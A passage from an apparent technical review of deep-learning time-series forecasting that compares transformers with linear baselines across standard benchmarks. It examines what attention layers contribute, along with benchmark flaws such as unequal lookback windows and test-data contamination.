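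The team also built iPatch, a hybrid of iTransformer and PatchTST, which achieved the best average rank. They then applied the Friedman test, which checks whether the models' rankings across datasets differ more than expected by chance. The p-value was 0.95, meaning that equally good models would produce differences at least this large 95% of the time. With only 14 datasets, the test could miss modest differences, so this does not prove that the models are equal.

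iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, which Brigato and colleagues report as a significant improvement (p = 0.05). An exact two-sided calculation gives p = 0.057. Six models form 15 pairs, and chance alone would produce about one result this strong among 15 comparisons, so the evidence for iPatch is weaker than they suggest. Their main conclusion does not depend on this result. The extended version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 networks and again finds that slight changes to the set-up alter which model looks best.

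### What an average error leaves out

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto object to the goal of lowering benchmark error as well as to the rules for comparing models. They ask what has improved when a model lowers MSE by 0.003. (On ETTh2, changing the test batch size from 1 to 32 moved PatchTST's error by twice as much.) They propose judging forecasts by how close they are to the observed values, how well they preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and how useful they are for decisions. They also recommend examining errors window by window, because an average can hide how much they vary. As an illustration, they show DLinear's best, typical and worst forecasts of oil temperature on ETTm2.

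They suggest, less convincingly, that pointwise errors penalise a model for smoothing over isolated outliers. No model can foresee random outliers in held-out data, so the penalty falls on all models alike. The forecast with the lowest expected MSE is the mean of the possible futures, which is already smooth. Their point about decisions is stronger, because a grid operator may lose far more from underestimating a peak than from overestimating it, and MSE treats the two errors equally. The paper does not test whether its proposed criteria would change the ranking of current models.

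### The case for shared benchmarks

Shared tests have also helped researchers correct the field's mistakes. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto themselves acknowledge that standardisation made results more comparable. Zeng and colleagues could challenge the early forecasting transformers with a linear baseline because everyone used the same datasets and horizons, and public code let others find the discarded batches.

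Forecasting competitions are an older example. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that they grew from 1,001 series in the M1 competition of 1982 to 100,000 in M4, where a neural model outperformed the traditional methods for the first time. M4 entrants had to submit forecasts before seeing the test values. The test data for the long-horizon benchmarks are public, so researchers can adjust their designs to them over many publications.

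Broader benchmarks can reduce that risk. Qiu and colleagues collected 25 multivariate datasets and 8,068 single series, and included classical methods that recent papers had left out. On NASDAQ stock data, vector autoregression, which extends the AR(p) model to several variables, had an error of 0.462, compared with 0.567 for PatchTST. Simple forecasts also belong in the comparison. On Exchange at H = 720, Ait Yahia and colleagues found that repeating the last value had an MSE of 0.810, compared with 0.916 for a fitted linear baseline.

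Researchers cannot tell from a ranking of complete models, even a fair one, which component produced the result. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) argue that current comparisons fail to explain the results because they overlook basic design choices and how those choices interact. To credit attention with a gain, researchers have to hold the lookback length, normalisation, tuning and the rest of the network fixed while they change the attention layer.

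### When the test data are in the training data

When a model is trained on one dataset, a chronological split keeps the test period out of its training data. A pretrained forecaster may have been trained on the test period anyway, because its developers may have collected the whole record from a public archive. With this test-data contamination, the model may partly reproduce memorized test values, and its score no longer measures extrapolation in time.

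Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues, which found that only about 6% (roughly 24) of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters had never appeared in any of the models' training collections. Meyer and colleagues also found that an overlap of just 0.1% could shift the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points. A dataset can still be new to one model, but very few could be used to compare all 22 on unseen data. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers acknowledge in the latest generation of benchmarks that nobody can reliably rule out such leakage any more.

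Simulated series avoid part of the problem, because a researcher who generates a new series from a known process can be sure that no model was trained on it and also knows the best possible forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues tested Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 this way. A model may still have been trained on similar series, because developers often add artificial series to the training data. Those used for TimesFM-3 include autoregressive and seasonal patterns and sudden shifts in level. It is unknown how training on similar series affects the results, and results on simulated processes may not carry over to real data.

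Researchers can instead test on real values recorded after the developers assembled the training collection. The training collection then cannot contain the test values themselves, but testing long horizons this way is slow because a year of hourly data contains only 12 separate spans of 720 hours.

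## The comparison with linear models

Until 2022, researchers compared forecasting transformers mostly with one another and with recursive models. Zeng and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, added a linear model that also predicts the whole horizon in one pass. It beat every transformer in their main comparison.

### Three linear models and nine datasets

The simplest of their models, Linear, is the linear baseline x̂ = Wx, where x is the lookback window of one variable. NLinear subtracts the last observed value x_L from the whole window, applies the weights and adds the value back:

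x̂ = W(x − x_L) + x_L

DLinear computes a trend t, which is a moving average over 25 steps, and applies separate weights to the trend and the remainder:

x̂ = W₁t + W₂(x − t)

Linear, DLinear and NLinear are all linear functions of the input window. DLinear splits the window into a moving average and a remainder, but a moving average is a weighted sum, so a single matrix W could reproduce any DLinear forecast. The split only changes how training finds the weights. NLinear is equivalent to Linear with the weights in each row of W forced to add up to one. If every value in the window rises by 10, NLinear's forecast also rises by 10, which helps when a series has a different level in the test period than in training.

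The competitors were Informer, Autoformer, FEDformer, LogTrans and Pyraformer, a transformer that applies attention at several time scales. The nine datasets include Exchange, which contains daily exchange rates for eight countries, and ILI, a US record of influenza-like illness that covers only 966 weeks. The table gives the MSE at the longest horizon, which is 60 weeks for ILI and 720 steps for the other datasets. "Repeat" is the naive forecast, and the last column gives the reduction in error across all four horizons.

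| Dataset | Best linear model | Best transformer | Repeat | Linear model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.203 | 0.246 | 1.647 | 17–27% |
| Traffic | 0.464 | 0.626 | 2.811 | 26–30% |
| Weather | 0.323 | 0.403 | 0.465 | 19–23% |
| Exchange | 0.643 | 1.195 | 0.823 | 34–46% |
| ILI | 1.819 | 2.770 | 5.893 | 34–48% |
| ETTh1 | 0.440 | 0.506 | 1.339 | 1–13% |
| ETTh2 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.588 | 14–26% |
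| ETTm1 | 0.425 | 0.543 | 1.319 | 17–22% |
| ETTm2 | 0.368 | 0.421 | 0.521 | 13–18% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise the margin as 20% to 50%. It reaches 20% in 21 of the 36 combinations of dataset and horizon, and is smallest, at 0.8%, on ETTh1 at H = 96. Each margin uses whichever of the three linear models did best on the test data. Plain Linear loses to FEDformer in three cases: ETTh1 at 336 and 720 steps, and ETTh2 at 720. The MSE of 1.420 printed for Pyraformer on ILI at 24 weeks must be a misprint, because the MAE beside it is 2.012 and an MSE cannot be smaller than the square of the MAE. If it were correct, it would beat NLinear's 1.683 and contradict the claim that linear models won everywhere.

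### What the exchange-rate result means

On the Exchange dataset, repeating the last value beat every transformer at every horizon. Its error was 45% lower than FEDformer's at 96 days and 31% lower at 720.

Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, for which the last value is the best forecast. Earlier values in the input window add almost nothing, so a model's extra flexibility mainly lets it fit noise. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the transformers overfitted sudden changes in the training data and then predicted trends that did not occur. The exchange-rate dataset can therefore reveal overfitting, but it is a poor test of whether a model captures long-range dependence.

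DLinear appears to beat the naive forecast at 720 days, scoring 0.643 against 0.823, but Linear and NLinear did worse than the naive forecast, at 0.964 and 1.033. The test period contains only two separate 720-day spans, so one well-guessed trend could account for DLinear's lead.

Informer also had a higher error than the naive Repeat forecast on ETTh2, with an MSE of 3.6 to 5.6 compared with 0.43 to 0.59. With errors that large, the model must have failed to learn even the current level of the series.

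### Longer windows, shuffled inputs and simpler networks

Zeng and colleagues next varied the lookback window from 24 to 720 steps while predicting 720 steps ahead. The linear models improved markedly with longer windows on most datasets. The transformers' accuracy mostly stayed level or fell, although they were supposed to be good at using distant values. The test does not show whether the cause was a flaw in attention or overfitting by the rest of the network.

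In another experiment, FEDformer and Autoformer received either the 96 hours just before the forecast or the 96 hours before those. The older window raised FEDformer's error on Electricity only from 0.251 to 0.265. The authors conclude that these models capture little more than slow, repeating structure. The shift is exactly four days, so both windows start at the same time of day and the daily cycle stays aligned. They did not test a linear model on the older window, so the result may reflect the data as much as the transformers.

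*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* tests whether the models use temporal order by shuffling the values in the input window or swapping its first and second halves. The table shows the average change in MSE.

| Dataset and change | Linear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, shuffled | +27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exchange, halves swapped | +47% | 0% | +1% | 0% |
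| ETTh1, shuffled | +81% | +73% | +57% | +2% |
| ETTh1, halves swapped | +5% | +3% | 0% | 0% |

On Exchange, the swap moves the most recent rate into the middle of the window. Linear's error rises because it relies on that rate. The transformers' errors hardly change, so they were not using the one value that matters, which explains why they did worse than Repeat. On ETTh1, each half covers a whole number of days, so a swap preserves the time of day and does little harm to any model. Full shuffling destroys the daily cycle and hurts FEDformer and Autoformer almost as much as Linear. Those two models therefore use order when the data have a clear cycle, but both replace ordinary self-attention with operations built for periodic data. Informer, which keeps a sparse form of self-attention, is almost unaffected by changes in order. Its error on ETTh1 was already 0.974 at H = 96, about what a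 constant forecast would achieve, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Removing the position encoding on the Traffic dataset raised Informer's error from 0.719 to 1.035 at a horizon of 96 steps, and from 0.864 to 1.472 at 720. Informer's tokens are single time steps, so it relies heavily on the encoding. Removing the calendar inputs, such as the hour and day of the week, did little harm at 96 steps but raised Informer's error to 1.259 at 720. FEDformer was slightly more accurate without position encodings. Removing both inputs hurt Autoformer at long horizons, raising its error at 720 steps from 0.638 to 1.300.

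The authors also converted Informer into a linear model in stages, with every version reading 96 steps:

| Dataset, H = 96 | Informer | Attention replaced by linear layers | Only embedding and a linear layer | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 0.847 | 1.003 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| ETTh1 | 0.865 | 0.613 | 0.454 | 0.400 |

Replacing attention reduced the error in seven of the eight settings tested. The exception is the first row here, where nearly all the improvement came from removing other parts of the network. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against Informer as a whole than against attention in particular.

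In the paper's timing tests, three of the four alternatives to full attention designed to reduce computation were slower than an ordinary transformer. With 96 input steps and 720 output steps on the Electricity dataset, an ordinary transformer with a one-pass decoder took 26.8 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 40.5 for FEDformer, 49.3 for Informer and 164.1 for Autoformer. Pyraformer was faster, at 3.4 milliseconds, but DLinear needed only 0.4. Informer and FEDformer used less memory than the ordinary transformer.

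### Unequal windows and small datasets

In the main comparison, the linear models received 336 past steps as input and the transformers received 96. Zeng and colleagues argue that this gave each type of model its best setting, because linear models underfit with short windows and transformers overfit with long ones.

Later papers make it possible to check. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *iTransformer*, gave all models 96 steps, while Nie and colleagues reran FEDformer with six windows from 24 to 720 steps and kept its best result. Averaged over the four horizons, the errors are:

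| Model and window | Traffic | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| FEDformer, 96 steps | 0.610 | 0.214 |
| DLinear, 96 steps | 0.625 | 0.212 |
| FEDformer, best of six windows | 0.604 | 0.207 |
| DLinear, 336 steps | 0.434 | 0.166 |

With the same short input window, the two models perform almost equally well. DLinear's large advantage comes from ten additional days of history. FEDformer could also take this history as input, but its forecasts did not improve. The objection to unequal windows is stronger on ETTm1, where choosing FEDformer's window length reduces DLinear's lead to between 5% and 8%.

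Another objection is that transformers need more data than these benchmarks provide. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training FEDformer and Autoformer on one year of Traffic instead of the full training period of about 12,300 hours. The error fell in seven of eight cases, so they concluded that the amount of data was not the limiting factor. But the cut removed less than a third of the record, and its effect is weak evidence of what a hundred times more data would do.

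### PatchTST: patches and separate variables

The early transformers usually merged all variables at one time step into a single token. On Traffic, each token combined the readings of 862 road sensors at one hour, and attention had to compare hours using this mixture. Each of PatchTST's 42 tokens is instead a patch of consecutive time steps from a single variable. Like the earlier linear models, PatchTST forecasts each variable separately with the same weights, a design called channel independence.

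In Nie and colleagues' tests on Traffic at H = 96, FEDformer with a 336-step window had an MSE of 0.597. A channel-independent transformer with one token per step reached 0.397, slightly better than DLinear's 0.410, and PatchTST, which adds patches, reached 0.367. Separating the variables therefore gave most of the improvement. Patches also made training 22 times faster. Unlike the older transformers, PatchTST kept improving as its window grew to 720 steps.

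Nie and colleagues compared PatchTST with DLinear but left out NLinear. Adding NLinear's results from Zeng and colleagues changes the picture on the ETT datasets. All three models here read 336 steps, and the errors are averages over the four horizons:

| Dataset | PatchTST | DLinear | NLinear | PatchTST against the better linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.433 | 9% lower |
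| Weather | 0.230 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 7% lower |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 3% lower |
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.423 | 0.413 | 1% higher |
| ETTh2 | 0.331 | 0.431 | 0.343 | 4% lower |
| ETTm1 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 0.366 | 1% lower |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.267 | 0.258 | equal |

On ETTh2, PatchTST leads DLinear by 23% but NLinear by only 4%. Zeng and colleagues found that the level of this dataset shifts between the training and test periods. PatchTST and NLinear both adjust for the level of each window, while DLinear does not. The 4% lead is also small compared with the effect of discarding test windows, which could change PatchTST's error on the same dataset by 17%. PatchTST's advantages on Traffic and Weather are harder to dismiss.

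### iTransformer: attention between variables

iTransformer turns the whole lookback window of each variable into one token. Traffic then gives 862 tokens, one per sensor, and attention decides how much each sensor's forecast draws on the others. A small feed-forward network reads the 96 past values of each variable, and another produces the future values. Both have fixed weights for each time step, so attention no longer runs over time and the model needs no position encoding.

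Liu and colleagues present the design as proof that forecasters had misused the transformer. They also accept much of the criticism from Zeng and colleagues, including that attention suits the time dimension poorly. Their results therefore support using attention between variables, but not the original case for using it between distant time steps.

When every model was given 96 input steps, iTransformer's advantage over linear models was largest on datasets with many related series. Its average MSE was 0.428 on Traffic, compared with 0.625 for DLinear, and 0.178 on Electricity, compared with 0.212. On PEMS, a group of California road-traffic datasets with 170 to 883 sensors, iTransformer averaged 0.119 and DLinear 0.320. Linear models were slightly ahead on datasets with only seven or eight variables. RLinear, a linear layer with instance normalisation, averaged 0.380 on the ETT datasets,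 compared with 0.383 for iTransformer, and DLinear averaged 0.354 on Exchange, compared with 0.360.

The short window exaggerates the lead on Traffic. DLinear reaches 0.434 there with 336 steps, almost the same as iTransformer with 96.

### CATS: queries from the future

Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Are Self-Attentions Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, removed self-attention but kept cross-attention, in which the queries come from a different source than the keys and values. In their model, CATS, each patch of the horizon has its own learned query. The lookback patches supply the keys and values:

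softmax(Q_future K_pastᵀ/√d) V_past

With patches of 24 steps, for example, a horizon of 720 has 30 queries and a window of 336 has 14 keys, giving 420 scores per head. Past patches never attend to one another, and neither do future patches. Each query has a fixed position in the horizon, and its scores determine how much each past patch contributes to the forecast there. The attention weights in CATS still depend on the content of the window through the keys, unlike the weights of a linear layer.

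All horizon patches share one output layer, so the model has about 355,000 parameters whether it predicts 96 or 720 steps. This much sharing made the forecasts for different patches too similar. Kim and colleagues countered this by randomly blocking the attention output during training, which forces the model to use the queries.

They compared models with equal windows at H = 720:

| Dataset and window | DLinear | PatchTST | CATS |
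|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1, 96 steps | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.450 |
| ETTm1, 336 steps | 0.426 | 0.418 | 0.407 |
| ETTm1, 1,440 steps | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.399 |
| ETTm1, 2,880 steps | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.395 |
| Weather, 96 steps | 0.346 | 0.351 | 0.342 |
| Weather, 336 steps | 0.325 | 0.320 | 0.314 |
| Weather, 2,880 steps | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.291 |

Kim and colleagues compared CATS with DLinear at seven input window lengths on each dataset, and CATS beat DLinear at all of them, by 0.5% to 6%. PatchTST fell behind DLinear at the longest windows. Kim and colleagues also report a broader comparison with 512-step inputs, but DLinear's errors there match those that Zeng and colleagues published for 336 steps, so that comparison does not use the same window length for every model.

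Replacing two of the three cross-attention layers with self-attention raised the error at H = 720 from 0.194 to 0.210 on Electricity and from 0.400 to 0.442 on ETTm1. All the experiments used a single random seed, but the error rose at every horizon on both datasets.

### Results with tuned windows

The fairest comparison lets every model choose its own window. Brigato and colleagues did this in 2025 and found DLinear, PatchTST and iTransformer nearly level in average rank. Lu, Meng and Chen (2026), in *ReNF*, tried windows of 336, 512 and 720 steps for every model and otherwise used the best published settings for the competitors. Their table also includes TimeBridge, a transformer from 2025, and their own ReNF, which has no attention. ReNF consists of linear and feed-forward layers that forecast a short part of the horizon first and then feed it back in to forecast a longer part. The average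 MSE over four horizons was:

| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeBridge | ReNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.418 | 0.397 | 0.395 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Electricity | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.163 | 0.152 | 0.145 |
| Weather | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
| Solar | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| ETTh1 | 0.425 | 0.419 | 0.439 | 0.401 | 0.391 |
| ETTh2 | 0.470 | 0.351 | 0.370 | 0.345 | 0.327 |
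| ETTm1 | 0.356 | 0.349 | 0.361 | 0.349 | 0.331 |
| ETTm2 | 0.259 | 0.256 | 0.269 | 0.247 | 0.243 |

iTransformer's lead over DLinear on Traffic falls from 32% with 96 steps to under 6% with tuned windows. PatchTST leads DLinear by 5% on Traffic, 7% on Weather and 11% on Solar, which records the output of 137 solar plants. It leads by 1% to 2% on three ETT datasets and trails by 2% on Electricity. iTransformer loses to DLinear on those same three ETT datasets. The 25% gap on ETTh2 again reflects the missing adjustment for level, since NLinear's 0.343 in the earlier results would beat PatchTST here.

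Better linear models narrow the gap on Traffic too. CycleNet-Linear, which learns a repeating cycle, reached 0.406 in the published results that Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged, about halfway between DLinear and iTransformer. Changes in training can also reduce error by as much as the remaining differences between models. *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025) reports that a new training loss, which compares frequency components of the forecast instead of separate time steps, reduced iTransformer's average MSE by 5.2% over 11 datasets.

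TimeBridge has a larger advantage over DLinear, at 9% on Electricity and Weather, 15% on Traffic and 18% on Solar. ReNF matches or beats TimeBridge on all of these datasets except Traffic without using attention, so a transformer's lead over DLinear does not by itself show that attention is useful. The comparison somewhat favours ReNF, because Lu and colleagues tuned its learning rate and depth and averaged its weights during training. On Traffic, the dataset with the most variables, TimeBridge leads ReNF by 2% but needs about 20 times as much arithmetic.

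## What the attention layer does in trained forecasters

To isolate the effect of attention, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, changed only the attention weights in PatchTST, iTransformer and several other forecasters. They concluded that the transformer blocks in these models often work as plain feed-forward networks.

### Four substitutes for the attention weights

An attention head mixes information from different tokens, using weights computed from their content. Liang and colleagues trained models with four substitutes for these weights, softmax(QKᵀ/√d). The table shows the substitutes applied to patch C from the earlier example with patches A, B and C.

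| Weights | What C puts on A, B and C | Mixes tokens | Depends on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.576, 0.140, 0.284 | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed, learned in training | The same three numbers in every window | Yes | No |
| Average | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Yes | No |
| Identity | 0, 0, 1 | No | No |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | No | No |

When the attention weights are set to zero, the residual connection still carries each token to the feed-forward layer. The blocks then process each token separately, and in PatchTST only the output layer combines them. In iTransformer, where each token is a whole variable, the model forecasts each variable only from its own past. Zero weights also leave the value matrix with no effect, which makes the model effectively smaller. Identity weights keep the value matrix in use and still prevent mixing between tokens.

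On most datasets the error hardly changed, and on some it fell. For PatchTST on ETTh1 at H = 96, the detailed tables list an MSE of 0.404 with ordinary attention, 0.392 with average weights, 0.384 with zero and 0.381 with identity. At H = 720 the figures are 0.559, 0.521, 0.467 and 0.459. The tables for iTransformer repeat all the PatchTST figures exactly, so one set must be a copying mistake, and the detailed tables document the effect for only one of the two models. The wrong set may be PatchTST's, because another table in the paper puts ordinary PatchTST at 0.383 on ETTh1, well below 0.404.

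Electricity and Traffic were exceptions. There, Liang and colleagues found that zero weights made the forecasts slightly worse, while average and fixed learned weights did not. They give figures for Timer, a transformer pretrained on many series:

| Weights in Timer | Electricity | Traffic | Weather | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.166 | 0.368 |
| Average | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.172 | 0.365 |
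| Identity | 0.155 | 0.397 | 0.174 | 0.382 |
| Zero | 0.154 | 0.394 | 0.171 | 0.393 |

Setting the attention weights to zero raises the error by 16% on Electricity and 13% on Traffic. Weighting all tokens equally instead avoids 90% of that increase on Electricity and 82% on Traffic. On these two datasets, the model's accuracy depends on information from other tokens, but weighting those tokens by content lowers the error by only about 2%.

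Liang and colleagues' claim that their results are consistent across models is too strong for Lag-Llama, another pretrained forecaster. On exchange rates, its CRPS, a measure of forecast error, rose from 0.015 to 0.019 when average weights replaced its attention weights, to 0.059 with zero weights and to 0.115 with identity weights. On solar power, averaging raised it from 0.381 to 0.489. On a set of hospital records, however, all three substitutes did better than the original attention.

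### Attention maps that barely change

Fixed weights can replace attention with little loss of accuracy if attention computes nearly the same weights in every window. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Gating Attention for Efficient Time Series Forecasting*, checked how similar the weights are in the first layer of TimeXer. They compared the attention maps, the full tables of weights, for four windows of ETTm1, some with similar shapes and some with different ones. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, ranged from 0.885 to 0.975 across the attention heads.

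Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated maps have a fairly high cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared maps from 100 windows with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each row. Cosine similarity was higher among the original maps than among the shuffled ones by 0.181 on ETTm1, 0.131 on ETTh1 and 0.076 on Exchange, so the maps do share a pattern, though it is weaker for exchange rates.

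When they replaced the computed weights on ETTm1 with one learned map per head, the MSE rose only from 0.315 to 0.318. Their own method, Self-Gating Attention, adds a second set of weights that does vary between windows. For each past position i it computes the average squared entry of the value vector,

eᵢ = (1/d) Σⱼ vᵢⱼ²

and gives more weight to positions where this number is large. The method never compares one token with another, so it needs no queries or keys. The table gives the MSE in TimeXer, averaged over the four standard horizons.

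| Dataset | Ordinary attention | Shared map only | Self-Gating Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.442 | 0.448 | 0.435 |
| ETTh2 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.366 |
| ETTm1 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.378 |
| ETTm2 | 0.274 | 0.276 | 0.271 |
| Exchange | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.363 |
| Weather | 0.241 | 0.242 | 0.237 |

A shared map comes within 2% of ordinary attention on every dataset. Adding the part that varies with the window lowers the error by a further 1% to 5%. The window's content therefore holds some useful information about where to attend, but query–key matching extracts little of it. The tests leave out Electricity and Traffic, the two datasets where mixing mattered most in Liang and colleagues' results.

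### Disturbing a model after training

A network trained without attention can learn to do the same work elsewhere. To find out what a finished model relies on, Liang and colleagues trained PatchTST normally and then disturbed its attention weights:

A = (1 − α) softmax(QKᵀ/√d + ε) + α/T

Here T is the number of tokens, ε is random noise and α sets how far the weights move towards a plain average. At α = 1, every token gets weight 1/T. Disturbing attention hardly changed the forecasts, even at full strength, but disturbing the feed-forward layers in a similar way made them much worse.

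Noise inside a feed-forward layer is the more severe disturbance, though, because it can push the layer's output outside the range that later layers received in training. With noise in the attention layer, the softmax still produces a weighted average of genuine value vectors.

Removing the attention output increases the error more. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, set it to zero in trained PatchTST models on eight datasets at H = 96. The mean MSE rose by 14.4%, from 0.231 to 0.264, whereas removing the feed-forward layers from the trained models raised it by 35.1%. When they instead trained PatchTST without attention from the start, the mean MSE was 0.235, only 2.0% above the full model, and the gap was at most 5.4% on any one dataset. A trained PatchTST therefore relies on its attention layers, but mostly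 because its other layers have adapted to their output.

Attention matters more in iTransformer, where it connects variables, than in PatchTST. Kim and Kim divided the average damage from removing attention by the average damage from removing the feed-forward layers. The ratio was 1.32 for iTransformer and 0.45 for PatchTST. However, on four of the eight datasets, removing iTransformer's feed-forward layers did more damage than removing its attention, and the two models read windows of different lengths.

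### A single token and no position encodings

Liang and colleagues also lengthened PatchTST's patches step by step, without overlap, until one patch filled the whole lookback window. The error stayed almost the same throughout, even with a single patch, when attention has nothing to compare because the softmax always gives the only token a weight of 1. As patches get longer, the embedding matrix and the feed-forward layers do more of the combining of time steps in place of attention, and they evidently do it equally well.

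In another experiment, the position encodings of two trained models were set to zero. The accuracy of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and classifies it, fell from 89.8% to 32.4% on small photographs in ten classes. PatchTST's MSE stayed at 0.142.

Liang and colleagues point out that PatchTST still uses order through the position-specific weights of its output layer. But its attention layers make no important use of position. The learned position encodings are consistent with this, since how similar two encodings are is unrelated to the distance between their positions, whereas in the vision transformer neighbouring positions have similar encodings.

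### Forecasters built on language models

Some forecasters use a far larger stack of attention layers taken from a language model. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three of them: OneFitsAll and CALF, which use GPT-2, and Time-LLM, which uses LLaMA. All three turn a series into tokens, pass these through the language model and convert the result into a forecast. Tan and colleagues removed the language model or replaced it with a single untrained attention layer or transformer block, then trained the resulting model.

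Across 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one of three simpler versions without the language model beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. If all four versions of a model were equally good, one of the three simpler ones would come first in about 19.5 of 26 comparisons by chance. The OneFitsAll result therefore suggests that its language model makes no difference, while Time-LLM's language model seems to make its forecasts worse. On the Weather dataset, Time-LLM also has 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train, compared with about 0.2 million parameters and two minutes for the simpler versions.

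Pretraining on text did not help either. Tan and colleagues gave CALF's language model random starting weights and trained it on the series. This version had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons, and the original in 3. Shuffling the input hurt the original models about as much as the simpler ones. With only 10% of the training data, Time-LLM and its version without a language model each had the lower error in 8 comparisons.

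The same experiments contain a small result in favour of attention. On Traffic, a single attention layer beat no attention in all three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Language model | Nothing in its place | One attention layer | One transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| CALF | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.430 | 0.426 |
| OneFitsAll | 0.420 | 0.439 | 0.415 | 0.409 |

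The attention layer lowers the MSE by 2% to 5%, but on ETTh1 it raised the error in two of the three forecasters. In OneFitsAll, the error rose from 0.417 to 0.465. Liang and colleagues found that averaging is also enough on Traffic, so the gain there may come from mixing tokens alone.

### A dataset on which attention should help

The standard benchmarks may not require attention. Liang and colleagues therefore built an artificial series in which the position of the important information in the window keeps changing. The series is the sum of a sine wave with a period of 100 steps, a little noise, and a triangular pulse that lasts 10 steps and recurs every 80. A state machine with four states, numbered 0 to 3, sets the height of each pulse to half the current state's number. The next state depends only on the current one, and some transitions are random while others are deterministic.

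To predict the next pulse, a model has to find the latest one, read its height and apply the transition rule. The window can start at any point in the cycle, so the latest pulse can be anywhere in the last 80 steps. Fixed weights cannot adjust to the pulse's position, but attention could, by giving a high weight to whichever patch contains it.

PatchTST did not learn to do this. Liang and colleagues gave it 336 steps, cut into 21 patches, of which four or five contained part of a pulse. In all three blocks, the patches with a pulse received almost the same distribution of attention as those without. Consistent with this, PatchTST sometimes missed state 2 even though the preceding state determines it, and it often predicted a height near that of state 1 when the true state was 3. A version with 16 heads did little better than one with a single head.

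This is the strongest evidence that the problem is not only in the benchmarks. In this series, the right weights depend on content and follow a simple rule, but the trained attention layers still spread their weight almost regardless of the pulses.

### Whether the embedding is at fault

Liang and colleagues blame the way the tokens reach the attention layer. In a language model, each word has its own entry in a table of vectors, so training can place any two words as close together or as far apart as the task requires. PatchTST multiplies each patch by one matrix E. Queries and keys are again matrix products, and two matrices in a row are equivalent to one:

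(xE)W^Q = x(EW^Q)

Position encodings aside, the first attention layer therefore compares raw patches, and the embedding has not prepared anything for it.

For example, a linear embedding has no direction for "this patch is volatile" that a query could match. The patches (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both swing sharply, and (0, 0) is flat. Any linear embedding puts the flat patch exactly halfway between the other two, so no weighted sum of the embedded values can put both swinging patches on one side of a threshold and the flat one on the other.

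Kim and Kim found the same when they trained linear classifiers to read properties of a patch from its token inside PatchTST. Directly after the embedding, the classifiers were at least 94.9% accurate at telling whether the patch rises or falls. Volatility, roughness and the spread of power over frequencies were each divided into four classes, so guessing would give 25%, and accuracy was between 27.7% and 54.9%. The first attention layer raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on average, and the feed-forward layer after it added another 20.4.

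Other results suggest that the embedding is not the main cause. When Liang and colleagues froze PatchTST's embedding at its random starting values, the error changed by no more than 0.001 on each of the seven datasets. A random matrix that turns 16 numbers into 128 loses no information, and later layers can adapt to it, so this result does not support their view that the embedding is useless. Their test of nonlinear embeddings in PatchTST, on Weather at H = 96, is stronger evidence. If the linear embedding were holding attention back, ordinary attention should have clearly beaten averaging in this test. The errors were 0.154 for ordinary attention and 0.155 for averaging with a small feed-forward network as the embedding, and 0.158 and 0.155 with a residual network. Liang and colleagues accept that the linear embedding is not the only cause.

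The vision transformer also has a linear embedding, but its accuracy depends on attention. When Liang and colleagues replaced attention with averaging in the first four of its eight blocks, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.1%. The same change in the last four blocks reduced it to 44.2%. They infer that the early feed-forward layers build useful features, which the later attention layers then compare. PatchTST also has feed-forward layers, so its second and third blocks compare processed patches, but on the state-machine series they ignored the pulses too. Adding more blocks did not significantly improve results on the benchmarks. Liang and colleagues suspect that a patch of 16 numbers holds too little information to fill 128 dimensions, whereas an image patch for a standard vision transformer has 768 numbers.

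There is weak evidence that richer tokens help. In *Patch-Level Tokenization with CNN Encoders and Attention for Improved Transformer Time-Series Forecasting* (2026), a convolutional network encodes each patch before the attention layer. Removing self-attention raised the MSE on a synthetic dataset to 0.547, compared with 0.059 to 0.076 for the full model at horizons of 8, 24 and 40 steps. This result comes from one artificial dataset, and the test did not try averaging in place of attention.

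### Whether training is at fault

Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *SAMformer*, proposed that training leads attention to a poor solution even when the network can represent a good one. Their test problem is linear:

Y = XW + noise

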